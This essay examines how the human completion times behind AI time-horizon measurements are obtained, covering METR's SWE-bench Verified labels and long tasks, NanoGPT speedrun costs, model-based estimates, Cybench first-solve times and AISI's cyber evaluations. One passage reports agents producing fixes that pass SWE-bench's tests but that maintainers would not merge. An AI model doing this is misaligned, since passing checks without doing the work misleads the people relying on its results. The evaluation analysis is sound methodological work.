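| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 min | 17 min | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min | 0.8 |

A line fitted to these six models' horizons on METR's own tasks gives a doubling time of about 155 days, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

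The two weakest models have horizons of about a minute on Verified, which are extrapolations because METR gave no task there a length below 3.9 minutes. Leaving these models out doesn't close the gap either, since the other four still give a doubling time of about 70 days on Verified and about 113 days on METR's tasks.

### METR's explanation

Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the time labels make the line from weak to strong models too steep. Annotators may underestimate how long contractors need, especially for easy tasks. That would make weak models' horizons too short. Stronger models' horizons would be less affected because they depend more on longer tasks, where the labels are more accurate.

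The evidence is seven timed attempts by METR's baseliners on six SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four of the tasks were labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and the baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Only the 8-minute attempt fell within the labelled range. The geometric mean of the four times is 32.9 minutes, which is 8.4 times METR's value of 3.9 minutes for that label. For the two tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours, the average was 132 minutes, close to METR's value of 120.

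These few times would be enough to explain the whole difference. The harder group takes 31 times as long as the easier one according to the labels (about five doublings), but only 4 times as long according to the baselines (two doublings). If contractors' times change at that rate over the whole scale, the 70 days become about 173, slightly more than the 155 on METR's own tasks.

However, with only four easy tasks, the 95% confidence interval for their geometric mean runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. If the true mean were 6 minutes, the adjusted doubling time would be only about 78 days, and most of the difference would remain. Brand and Denain also say the sample is too small for strong conclusions and note that METR doesn't specify how well the engineers knew the projects.

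If the labels are too short, the reason may be hindsight rather than familiarity with the codebase. The annotators had just read the solution, and people who know an answer tend to underestimate how long it would have taken them to find it. Kwa and colleagues describe the labels as meant to represent maintainers' time, and the factor of 8.4 lies within the 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code. But a few hours with a codebase don't make someone a maintainer. METR could separate the two causes by giving baseliners a few hours in the codebase before starting the clock. If they still took half an hour on the easy tasks, hindsight would be the more likely cause.

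### Other explanations

Adjusting the times in this way removes the steep trend, but it also gives all six models puzzlingly long horizons on Verified, two to four times as long as on METR's own tasks. Claude 3 Opus's horizon would be about 18 minutes, and o1's would be about 93 minutes.

Contamination, meaning that a model was trained on the tasks or their solutions, could explain part of this. The projects are public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so even the oldest of the six models could have been trained on them. OpenAI found in its 2026 audit that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of the issues word for word. But contamination would make the trend steeper only if it were worse in the later models than in the earlier ones. That is plausible, since the tasks circulated more widely after they were published in October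 2023, but OpenAI's audit covers only models released long after METR's six.

The mix of tasks also differs. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks in Verified are bug fixes and that nearly half come from Django, while METR's collection also includes machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Models may really have improved faster at small repairs to well-known Python code. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. A doubling time of 70 days is within that range, at the fast end. METR warns in the same comparison that such trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed distribution of task lengths, and for Verified that distribution came from the same labels.

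The software around the models may also have improved. METR ran its own tasks but took the Verified results from the benchmark's official repository, where developers submit runs that use their own agent software. GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with one such program and 33% with another, according to Brand and Denain. If the later models had better programs, some of the apparent progress came from those programs.

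Finally, agents may have become better at passing the tests than at fixing the issues. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed agents' proposed fixes for 95 of the issues. After METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected the original human fixes, the automated score was 24 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would accept. The automated score also rose about 10 points a year faster, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best at their release. Most of these models are also newer than the six used for the 70-day figure.

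In the same study, METR asked the maintainers how long they would need to fix each issue from scratch. Comparing their answers with the 2024 labels would show whether the labels resemble maintainers' times, but it could not rule out the effect of hindsight on the estimates, because the maintainers, like OpenAI's annotators, had already read a solution. Ruling that out would require timing people who haven't seen the fix, which METR has done for only six of the 500 tasks.

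## Long tasks whose human times are estimated

The human times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates because OpenAI never tried to time anyone. Most of METR's longest tasks also have estimated times, even though METR set out to time people.

In the 2025 paper, about one task in eight had an estimated time. METR more than doubled the number of tasks rated at 8 hours or more when it enlarged its collection for Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, but the number of these tasks with measured times fell by one.

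| | 2025 paper | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| – with measured times | 6 | 5 |
| – with estimated times | 8 | 26 |
| Measured share of the long tasks | 43% | 16% |

Even the five measured times may not be completion times. METR's announcement doesn't name the five tasks, but the collection contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, which METR rates at 8 hours because everyone worked on them for that long. Few other tasks could have a measured time that long, since METR stopped most attempts at around 8 hours. If the five are the RE-Bench tasks, no task of 8 hours or more in the collection has a length based on how long people took to finish it.

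METR needed longer tasks because few of its existing ones were still hard for agents. The original tasks mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The November 2026 update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times, as well as more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article describes METR's scale as the time human testers took to finish each task, but this was already untrue of most long tasks in January. In the update, Kinniment and colleagues cover human times in an appendix titled "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining".

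Some of the new tasks have no natural finishing time. In one, the agent designs an AI evaluation and METR's researchers judge whether it is useful. (They found none of the agents' designs useful.) A person could hand in a design after a day or a month, so a human time for this task means little without a standard of quality.

The long tasks added in January also made METR's ratings look more precise. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the model's horizon to 2.3 times. But the interval treats every task length as exact, so a rough guess of 20 hours narrows it as much as a measured 20 hours would. METR's January note on the limits of the metric relays a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, that a systematic error in the long tasks' times could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025. When abstractapplic dropped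 the tasks with estimated times from the 2025 data, the trend stayed almost the same. Doing this with Time Horizon 1.1 would remove 26 of the 31 long tasks.

### Why measured times are scarce

The cost of a baseline grows with the length of the task, and failed attempts cost money too. Suppose METR pays $80 an hour, wants four successful baselines per task, and 40% of attempts succeed. It then needs ten attempts on average. If the failures last as long as the successes, the wages without bonuses are:

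| Task length | Hours paid for | Wages per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | $1,600 |
| 16 hours | 160 | $12,800 |
| 40 hours | 400 | $32,000 |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 1,670 | $133,600 |

Timing people on a single month-long task would cost almost as much as the roughly $150,000 METR spent on baselining for the whole 2025 paper. Replacing the 26 estimated times in Time Horizon 1.1 with measured ones would cost about $330,000 even if each task took only 16 hours. In its January note, METR says it did "the least work we could" to establish a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were both so expensive.

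Recruitment also gets harder. A professional with a full-time job can do a two-hour task in an evening, but not a month-long one. METR would have to find people who are between jobs or can put other clients aside, and these people may be faster or slower than those who did the short tasks. Some would also drop out. If a tenth of those remaining left each working day, 59% would still be there after a week and 11% after a month of 21 working days. Those who stayed would probably be the ones making good progress, so their times would understate how long the whole group would take.

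METR found that the time horizons of models since 2024 double every 89 days. At that rate, they grow by about a quarter while one person works on a month-long task.

Timing short pieces of a long task separately and adding up the results would overestimate how long the whole task takes. On its ratings page, METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A person hired to do only the third day's work would first have to learn what happened on the first two, which would add to the total.

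A month of solitary work may not be a realistic task. According to the January note, most months-long work involves collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained. None of them involves interacting with another person.

### How an estimate is made

For tasks without reliable human times, METR's ratings page lists experts' estimates and completion times from quality-assurance tests as substitutes. In these tests, someone works through the task to check that the instructions make sense and the scoring works. The resulting time is measured rather than estimated, but METR cannot treat it as a baseline. It may be too long because the tester lost hours to a fault that METR later repaired, or too short because the task's author helped.

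A task author's own attempt has a similar weakness, because someone who has built a task around a hidden bug doesn't have to look for it. The author's time is useful mainly as a minimum, since it shows how long the work takes when nothing has to be discovered.

An unfinished attempt can provide a minimum for the estimate. If a qualified baseliner works steadily for 8 hours and doesn't finish, an estimate of 6 hours is hard to defend. Estimating the full time requires judging how much work was left. Measured times of similar tasks also help, but someone must first judge how similar the tasks are.

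Suppose a tester finished a task in 12 hours. A baseliner stopped after 8 hours with half of the automatic checks passing, which suggests 16 hours if the other half would have taken as long. A related task has a measured time of 6 hours, and this one seems to involve two and a half times as much work, which gives 15 hours. The geometric mean of 12, 16 and 15 is about 14 hours, which a researcher might reasonably use as the estimate.

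The three figures agree less than they seem to. People tend to do the easy parts first, so the second half of the checks might take twice as long as the first, which would raise the 16-hour estimate to 24. The factor of two and a half could as easily be two or three, and a researcher who already knows that the tester took 12 hours is likely to pick a factor that gives a similar result. METR leaves the final figure to the researcher's judgment, so the quality of an estimate depends on how much of this evidence the task has and how carefully the researcher discounts it.

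It isn't obvious whether such estimates are usually too long or too short. Software projects finish late more often than early because people overlook obstacles they haven't met. Reading the solution first, as SWE-bench's annotators did, also makes a task look shorter. But abstractapplic's playtester had an incentive to overstate the time, since reporting more hours earned them more. These errors don't reliably cancel out, and which is larger probably varies by task.

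### Comparisons with measured times

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR changed the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks (17%) it kept from the earlier collection. This suggests that task lengths are less settled than is assumed when fitting the curve.

However, the changes don't clearly show how accurate the old estimates were. For 13 of the 26 tasks, METR also changed the task definition, so the old time may have been right for the old version. The other 13 look more like corrections, but METR uses the word "estimate" for measured times too, so a new figure could come from an extra baseline, a recalculated average or a researcher's revised judgment. METR's announcement doesn't give the size or direction of the changes, but METR has published the data for both versions, so anyone can compare the old and new times.

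It is also unclear how the 26 new times affected the ratings. With the new collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed set of tasks and to chance, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new times from that of the 73 tasks it added and the 15 it removed. Repeating the calculation with the old times for the 13 tasks whose definitions stayed the same would isolate part of the new times' effect.

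Other comparisons involve very few tasks. In METR's baselines on SWE-bench tasks, people took much longer than the labelled times on the easy tasks, but close to the labelled times on the two tasks labelled 1 to 4 hours. Estimates may therefore be more accurate for longer tasks, but two tasks are too few to establish this, and neither took a full working day. The contradictory times for abstractapplic's HCAST task show that at least one of them is wrong, but not by how much.

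### What a 1% speed-up costs people

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, participants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Nobody timed how long the participants worked on these records. The work resembles the way AI companies improve their methods for training large models, though on a far smaller scale. Unlike the speedrun, many other parts of AI research have no single number to improve.

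In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated how long people had taken to achieve speed-ups, so that it could compare them with agents by calculating an agent's *expenditure horizon*. This is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. Calculating the horizon requires knowing how much each 1% speed-up costs when people do the work.

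METR interviewed two prolific contributors and asked how many hours they had spent on six of their records. The last column of the table shows those hours divided by the speed-up.

| Record | Speed-up | Reported hours (range) | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 |
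| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 (105–207) | 14 |

The average is 14 hours per 1%, but the values range from 4 to 53. The contributors' uncertainty matters less. The average would be 11 hours if every record had taken the shortest time in its range, and 21 if every record had taken the longest.

The larger problem is deciding which hours to count. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, separately from the work on any one record. That is about 28 hours for each of the contributor's 18 records, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. Counting this time would roughly double the hours for that contributor's records. METR left it out, along with the work behind the research papers that inspired some of the records, and says its figure is probably too low.

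METR also left out people who tried to set a record and never did, the same omission as with failed baselines. Here METR has some evidence that the omission is small, because ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up, with no sign of a large group of occasional participants. But the data don't show how many people gave up without contributing anything.

The two contributors also had prior experience. One spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and how to submit a result, and about 10 minutes on the most recent one. Both figures are extreme, and the contributor called the 10 minutes unrepresentative, but they show that an estimate based on prolific participants is closer to a maintainer's time than to a contractor's. Someone who had never seen the code would probably need much longer for the next 1%.

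### The language model's estimate

METR also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate how many hours of work each record took. It gave the model the code changes, the discussion around them and the timing logs. The instructions were to assume that one experienced machine-learning engineer started from the previous record, and to estimate the hours of research, programming and experimentation separately before adding them up. The estimates excluded the time that training runs took.

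In its instructions, METR warned the model about hindsight, because the model could see the answer and the people who did the work could not. METR also told it to allow for dead ends and not to assume that a small change was easy work. The instructions included a scale: about half an hour for changing a single setting, 10 hours for implementing a technique from a recent paper, and 35 hours or more for a real invention.

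The model's estimates averaged 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1% speed-up. For the six records from the interviews, they added up to about 90 hours, 37% less than the contributors' total of 142. The estimate was furthest off for record 46, whose contributor had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a fairly small change. The model estimated about 7 hours, so the warning about hindsight evidently didn't remove the bias.

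METR corrected for this by multiplying all of the model's estimates by 1.58, the ratio of the contributors' total to the model's. This raised the 10 hours per 1% to about 16 hours, which would cost $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500.

### Whether the two estimates are independent

METR writes that the interviews and the model both imply around 16 hours per 1%. Before the correction, the interviews implied 14 hours and the model 10. The correction makes the model's total for the six records equal the contributors' total, so the two estimates were almost bound to be close afterwards. If both contributors had remembered twice as many hours, the correction factor would also have doubled, and both methods would have given about 30 hours.

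The model adds some information because it covers the records that METR didn't ask about. Its uncorrected estimates come to about 9.2 hours per 1% on the six records and 10 hours across the recent ones, which suggests that the six took about a tenth less time per 1% than usual. Raising the contributors' 14.5 hours by about a tenth gives 16. Nearly all of the final figure therefore comes from what two people remembered about six records.

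METR puts a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.62 on the correction factor, which corresponds to about 11 to 26 hours per 1%. It calculated the interval by resampling the six records at random. The interval accounts for chance in which records METR asked about, but not for errors that affect all of them, such as faulty memories or the 500 hours METR didn't count.

Comparing the uncorrected figures is a fairer test. They differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is quite close for two such rough methods. The instructions may partly explain this agreement, since the model's average of 13 hours is near the middle of the scale METR gave it. If METR had described a typical paper-based technique as 20 hours of work instead of 10, the model would probably have given higher figures throughout.

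This uncertainty affects the comparison with agents. At an assumed human cost of $2,500 per 1%, METR found an expenditure horizon of $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, equivalent to 22 hours of human work, and $2,300 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At $1,000 per 1%, the horizons are $120 and $160, and at $10,000 they are $14,400 and $9,400. A tenfold increase in the assumed human cost therefore raises the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. METR argues that comparisons between models are more robust than the dollar amounts, but while Claude Opus 4.8 has the higher horizon under the two higher assumptions, GPT-5.5 does under the lowest.

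### Language models as estimators of human time

A language model can estimate the lengths of thousands of tasks for less than one human baseline costs. *WeirdML Time Horizons* relies on such estimates. The NanoGPT note is one of the few sources that compare them with the times people report, and its results are mixed, even after allowing for the small number of records.

METR had the model estimate each record twice, once from the complete change and once by adding up estimates for the individual steps, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.88. Both estimates for a record could still be too low, because a model that overlooks failed experiments will overlook them both times. For the six records with reported hours, METR describes the relationship between the model's estimates and the contributors' as weak. Multiplying the model's estimates by 1.58 corrects the average, but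 it raises record 46 only from 7 hours to 11, and the contributor reported 40.

By the model's estimates, original ideas took about eight times as much work per 1% speed-up as ideas borrowed from elsewhere. This difference may also be partly a product of METR's instructions, which included a field for each record's classification. METR also told the model that invented techniques had probably taken substantial time, and the model could have repeated that assumption without finding evidence for it in the code. Some of the difference arises because borrowed ideas tended to bring larger speed-ups.

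METR could test language models' time estimates more thoroughly on HCAST, where it has measured human times for dozens of tasks. It could ask a model to estimate how long each task takes people, first from the instructions alone and then after seeing the solution, to measure how much seeing the solution shortens the estimates. This test would provide little evidence about month-long tasks, but it could show whether errors grow as tasks lengthen from ten minutes to eight hours.

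*BRIDGE* (2026) takes a different approach and infers human time from how well AI models do. It uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from many models' successes and failures. On tasks with known human times, this difficulty rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the time:

log t = a + b × d

Here t is the human time, d is the difficulty, and a and b are constants fitted to tasks with existing human times, such as METR's. Once a and b are known, estimating the human time for a new task requires only AI models' results on it. For example, if tasks of difficulty 1 take people 30 minutes and tasks of difficulty 3 take 8 hours, each step in difficulty multiplies the time by 4, so a task of difficulty 4 should take 32 hours.

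*BRIDGE* reports that its predictions align well with the available human times for SWE-bench and for Cybench, a set of security challenges. The SWE-bench result is weaker support than it sounds, because annotators estimated those times. A prediction for a long task also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the tasks that people have completed. If each further step multiplied the time by 3 or 5 instead of 4, the 32 hours in the example would become 24 or 40.

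The method works only if the same tasks are hard for people and models, which is often not the case across different kinds of work. Agents' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when they operate a computer by looking at the screen than when they do software tasks. A 5-minute task of that kind is therefore about as hard for them as a software task of 3 to 8 hours, and a formula fitted to software tasks would estimate that it takes a person 3 to 8 hours. Difficulty also varies within AI research. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but at 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some of that gap may exist because the coding tasks take people longer, but any part that doesn't would cause errors in the predicted times.

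Using such predictions to calculate time horizons would also make an agent's rating depend on how other agents did, a problem that measured human times avoid. If the next generation of models became much better at one kind of task, the estimated difficulty of those tasks would fall, and so would their predicted human times, even though people would still take just as long to do them. When every model fails at a task, the results put no upper limit on its difficulty, so the formula can give only a minimum human time. This is most likely to happen with the longest tasks, for which METR has the fewest measured times.

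## Competition records and expert times in cybersecurity

Human times exist for cybersecurity tasks much longer than METR's time cap of about 8 hours, because people already attempt such tasks in competitions. In a capture-the-flag competition, teams try to solve security challenges that each hide a secret piece of text, the flag. A team submits the flag to prove it has solved the challenge. The organisers log when correct flags arrive, so benchmark developers can reuse the challenges and their human times without paying anyone.

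*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It rates the difficulty of each by its *first-solve time* ("first blood" to competitors), the time until the fastest team solved it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, a factor of 747.

First-solve times predicted fairly well which challenges agents could solve. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models without hints in 2024, none solved a challenge with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker ones succeeded. Models have improved greatly since then. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Sean Peters, a software engineer who studies AI and security, cites a success rate of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of Cybench. The 2024 results support using first-solve times to rank challenges, but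 they do not show how many minutes a typical professional would need. The ranking would be the same if every first-solve time were a seventh of the professional's time.

### What the clock records

A first-solve time can easily be several times shorter than the median solver's time, because it belongs to the fastest of many competitors. Suppose 100 people can all solve a challenge and their times are log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, close to METR's estimate for its baseliners. If F(t) is the share of people who need at most t hours, the chance that nobody has finished by then is (1 − F(t))^100. This equals one half when F(t) is about 0.7%, which is 2.46 standard deviations below the mean on the logarithmic scale. The fastest person is therefore typically quicker than the median by a factor of e^(0.8 × 2.46), or about seven.

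The factor is about 3.3 for 10 people and 13 for 1,000, so the first-solve time for the same challenge would be about a quarter as long in the larger competition. Cybench combines records from four competitions, so two challenges with the same first-solve time may not be equally hard.

Waiting to start a challenge has the opposite effect. Competitions normally release a challenge to everyone at once and log correct answers, but not when each team began. The first-solve time therefore runs from the release, even if nobody looks at the challenge for the first two hours. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical challenges with 100 competitors each.

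| Median working time | First-solve time if work starts at release | First-solve time if everyone starts 2 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| 3 hours | 25 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 20 hours | 2 hours 47 minutes | 4 hours 47 minutes |

With the wait, the recorded time for the easiest challenge is four times its true length, and the recorded time for the hardest is a quarter of its true length. The recorded times differ by a factor of only 2.3, although the true lengths differ by a factor of 40.

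In a large competition, though, somebody usually starts each challenge immediately. If 100 teams of five face 20 challenges, and the members of each team pick different ones at random, about 25 people start on each challenge at once. The fastest of those 25 is typically 4.6 times quicker than the median, so the recorded time is still much too short. Waiting matters more for challenges that look hard, since most teams may leave them until last.

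Teamwork also makes the recorded time shorter than the time one person would need. If three teammates solve a challenge together in two hours, the recorded time is two hours, but they did six hours of work. Whether this is an error depends on what the rating is meant to measure. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, defines a "hacking horizon" by the time that a top professional team of five would need. A strong team's elapsed time is the right kind of measurement for that definition, but METR's horizons refer to one person's work.

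First-solve times from large competitions are therefore probably too short as estimates of a typical professional's time. Correcting them would require knowing how many people tried each challenge and when they started. *BRIDGE* predicts human times from AI models' results, and its predictions reportedly match Cybench's human times, which might mean that the biases roughly cancel out. But the times span a factor of 747, so they can line up well with the predictions and still be several times too short. *BRIDGE* also leaves out the challenges that no model solved, so it can't be used to check the first-solve times of the hardest ones.

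### One engineer's estimates

Peters first applied METR's method to security in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), a self-funded project covering 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Only the 40 Cybench tasks (7%) had human times from competition records.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human times | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | estimates, guided by timing some tasks |
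| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | estimates with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | estimates with AI help, using easier Cybench tasks for comparison |
| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | estimates with AI help, using Cybench tasks for comparison |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | first-solve times, nearly all unchanged |

Peters set a few reference times by hand, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate some of the others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters is not a security professional and relied more on the model for longer, more complex tasks.

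The best models had a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software. Peters suspected that the human times explained much of the gap, because elite competitors are probably much faster than METR's baseliners. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a first-solve time is the fastest in a group, not a typical expert's time. Peters agreed and added that these times had also been the main reference for the other competition tasks. Any bias in the 40 first-solve times could therefore have affected another 150 estimates.

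If all the human times were too short by a factor of seven, correcting them would raise the horizon from 6 minutes to 42, and most of the gap would disappear. However, the estimates for the shortest tasks did not rely on Cybench, and other parts of the set-up also limited the models' performance. Each model had only one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times in a competition challenge. Peters also thought that security work might be harder for models, since one wrong step can ruin a long attempt without any sign of what went wrong.

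Peters had hoped to collect submission logs from the competitions' websites, but most of the old pages were missing or inaccessible, and the benchmarks' creators didn't reply to requests. With full logs, Peters could have used the median successful team's time instead of the fastest team's, but the logs would still not have shown when each team started.

### Ten security professionals

By November 2025, Peters and Jack Payne planned to pay a security expert to estimate task times and to reconcile the estimates with first-solve times where those existed. They also wanted to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which have no first-solve times because they are built on real vulnerabilities instead of competition puzzles. Earlier that year, METR had named CVE-Bench among the benchmarks that lacked human times and would benefit from baselines.

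The study grew beyond this plan. In *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Peters reports that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia, and to a study with ten security professionals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes the result as a dataset of 291 tasks with "time estimates calibrated by 10 offensive cybersecurity professionals". The professionals also attempted tasks themselves. In its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research offered paid short-term work on tasks matched to each person's skills and asked for real-world time data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (2026), Jeremy Miller, who collaborated with Peters and Payne, also describes a human baseline study alongside the tests of AI models.

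The matching matters because many technically skilled people can't do these tasks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices and technical users attempted capture-the-flag challenges with up to eight hours and help from AI chatbots. Even participants with some security background found the harder challenges very difficult. Timing such people would produce mostly failed attempts, so a usable human time for a hard challenge has to come from a fairly small group of specialists.

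The share of measured times is public for one of the benchmarks, CyBashBench. *Think Fast*, which reuses 127 CyBashBench tasks, reports measured times from the Lyptus study for 36 of them (28%) and takes the geometric mean where a task has several times. These tasks are among the quickest to time because they take seconds or minutes. The share could be lower for tasks that take hours, unless Lyptus deliberately spent most of its experts' time on those.

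Some of the early CyBashBench estimates may also have been too short. Peters's original estimates were all 30 seconds or less, while *Think Fast* gives a range of 1 second to 6 minutes. This is weak evidence, because the 127 tasks may include some that Peters added or changed later. A proper test would compare the estimate and the measured time for each task. Neither Clark nor The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports such a comparison or gives the measured share for all 291 tasks. Lyptus has published its data, which outsiders can examine.

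With only ten people for 291 tasks, each would have to complete about 29 to provide even one time per task, whereas METR had about 140 baseliners for the 189 tasks in HCAST. Matching tasks to skills makes each time more relevant, but it can also leave one or two people setting the times for a whole speciality. If the only cryptography specialist works twice as fast as most others in that field, all the cryptography tasks will look half as long as they should.

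Lyptus found 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about 30 times the 6 minutes Peters had found for the best models of mid-2025. The trend Lyptus reports, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, accounts for less than half of this increase. Over the roughly ten months between the models, that trend would raise the horizon about 3.4 times, from 6 minutes to 20.

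The remaining factor of nine could come from new human times, a different mix of tasks, more generous conditions for the models or unusually capable new models. According to The Decoder, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes) increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, with the same tasks and human times. Lyptus could isolate the effect of the human times by refitting its newest results with Peters's old estimates on the tasks both studies used.

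### The UK AI Security Institute's task times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also moved from estimates towards measured times. For its security results, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used experts' estimates of how long each task would take a human expert. By May 2026, AISI had timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its "narrow" suite, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Each task in the suite is self-contained and tests particular skills, much like a competition challenge. The other times are still expert estimates, which AISI says could be too high or too low.

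The May post doesn't give the number of experts or tasks, the experts' qualifications, how AISI averages several people's times, or what it does with failed attempts. It also doesn't compare estimates with measured times, although AISI probably has both for many tasks, since it used estimates before it began timing people. If experts had typically guessed 2 hours for tasks that took 3, for example, AISI could lengthen the remaining estimates by half. That correction would work only if the timed tasks resembled the untimed ones.

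New human times could also have affected the trend that AISI reports. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' security horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it lowered the figure to 4.7 months. It describes the change as an acceleration but does not say whether the human times changed between the two estimates. AISI found that leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but it reports no similar test for the human times.

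The human time estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. Only six tasks in the narrow suite are rated at 8 hours or more, the longest at 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human baselines for them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Because the models almost never failed on long tasks, the results can't show the task length at which their success rates start to fall. If the six tasks take experts half as long as AISI estimates, the longest task the models have reliably solved is 6 hours instead of 12.

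### The 20-hour network attack

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that ends with control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. The post does not say how AISI arrived at this figure or whether any professional has been timed on the full range, but it refers to a separate paper for a more detailed description.

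AISI does not use the 20-hour estimate in its time horizons, which it calculates from the narrow suite alone because it has only two ranges. But the estimate gives an idea of how much work the models are doing. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10 by May. The newer version therefore succeeded more often than not at two and a half days of professional work, if the estimate is right. If people need only 10 hours, the range is comparable to the longest tasks in the narrow suite, which the newer version already solved every time.

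The estimate is less useful for attempts that stop partway. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. If all steps took people equally long, about 37 minutes each, 22 steps would be nearly 14 hours of human work. But some steps may take minutes and others half a day, so converting steps into hours requires knowing how long each one takes a person.

Timing professionals on separate steps would be cheaper than timing them on the whole attack, but the total could be too high or too low. Catching up on the earlier work would add time, while someone given only step 20 would not have to spend time working out that it is the right next step. Having three professionals attempt the whole range would avoid both problems and take about 60 hours of paid work if AISI's estimate is right.

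## Reported hours in office, freelance and computer-use benchmarks

For office and freelance work, which has no competition logs, the people who did a task can report how long it took. Asking them costs far less than hiring someone to repeat the work under observation. Timing one person on each task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, would take about 11,400 hours, more than four times the hours spent on baselining for METR's 2025 paper.

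### Professionals' reports in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI has published 220 of them. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a slide deck, a legal memo or an engineering drawing. Professionals wrote the tasks based on real work from their jobs. They needed at least 4 years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average.

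When submitting a task, the author reported how long it takes in practice. Several reviewers from the occupation checked the figure and corrected errors. Nobody timed the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the experts may have reported too many or too few hours. A reviewer can tell when a 40-hour audit is listed as 4 hours, but not when a 7-hour report is listed as 5. In the full set, the quartiles are exactly 2, 4 and 8 hours, which suggests that many people reported round numbers. OpenAI paid the authors, and if their pay rose with the hours they reported, they had the same incentive as abstractapplic's playtester to overstate their hours.

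The people who wrote GDPval's tasks knew their own work thoroughly, so their hours are closer to a maintainer's time than to a contractor's. But those hours may include time spent finding out what the client wanted and where the data was, which the agent doesn't have to do because GDPval's requests supply that context. When OpenAI cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

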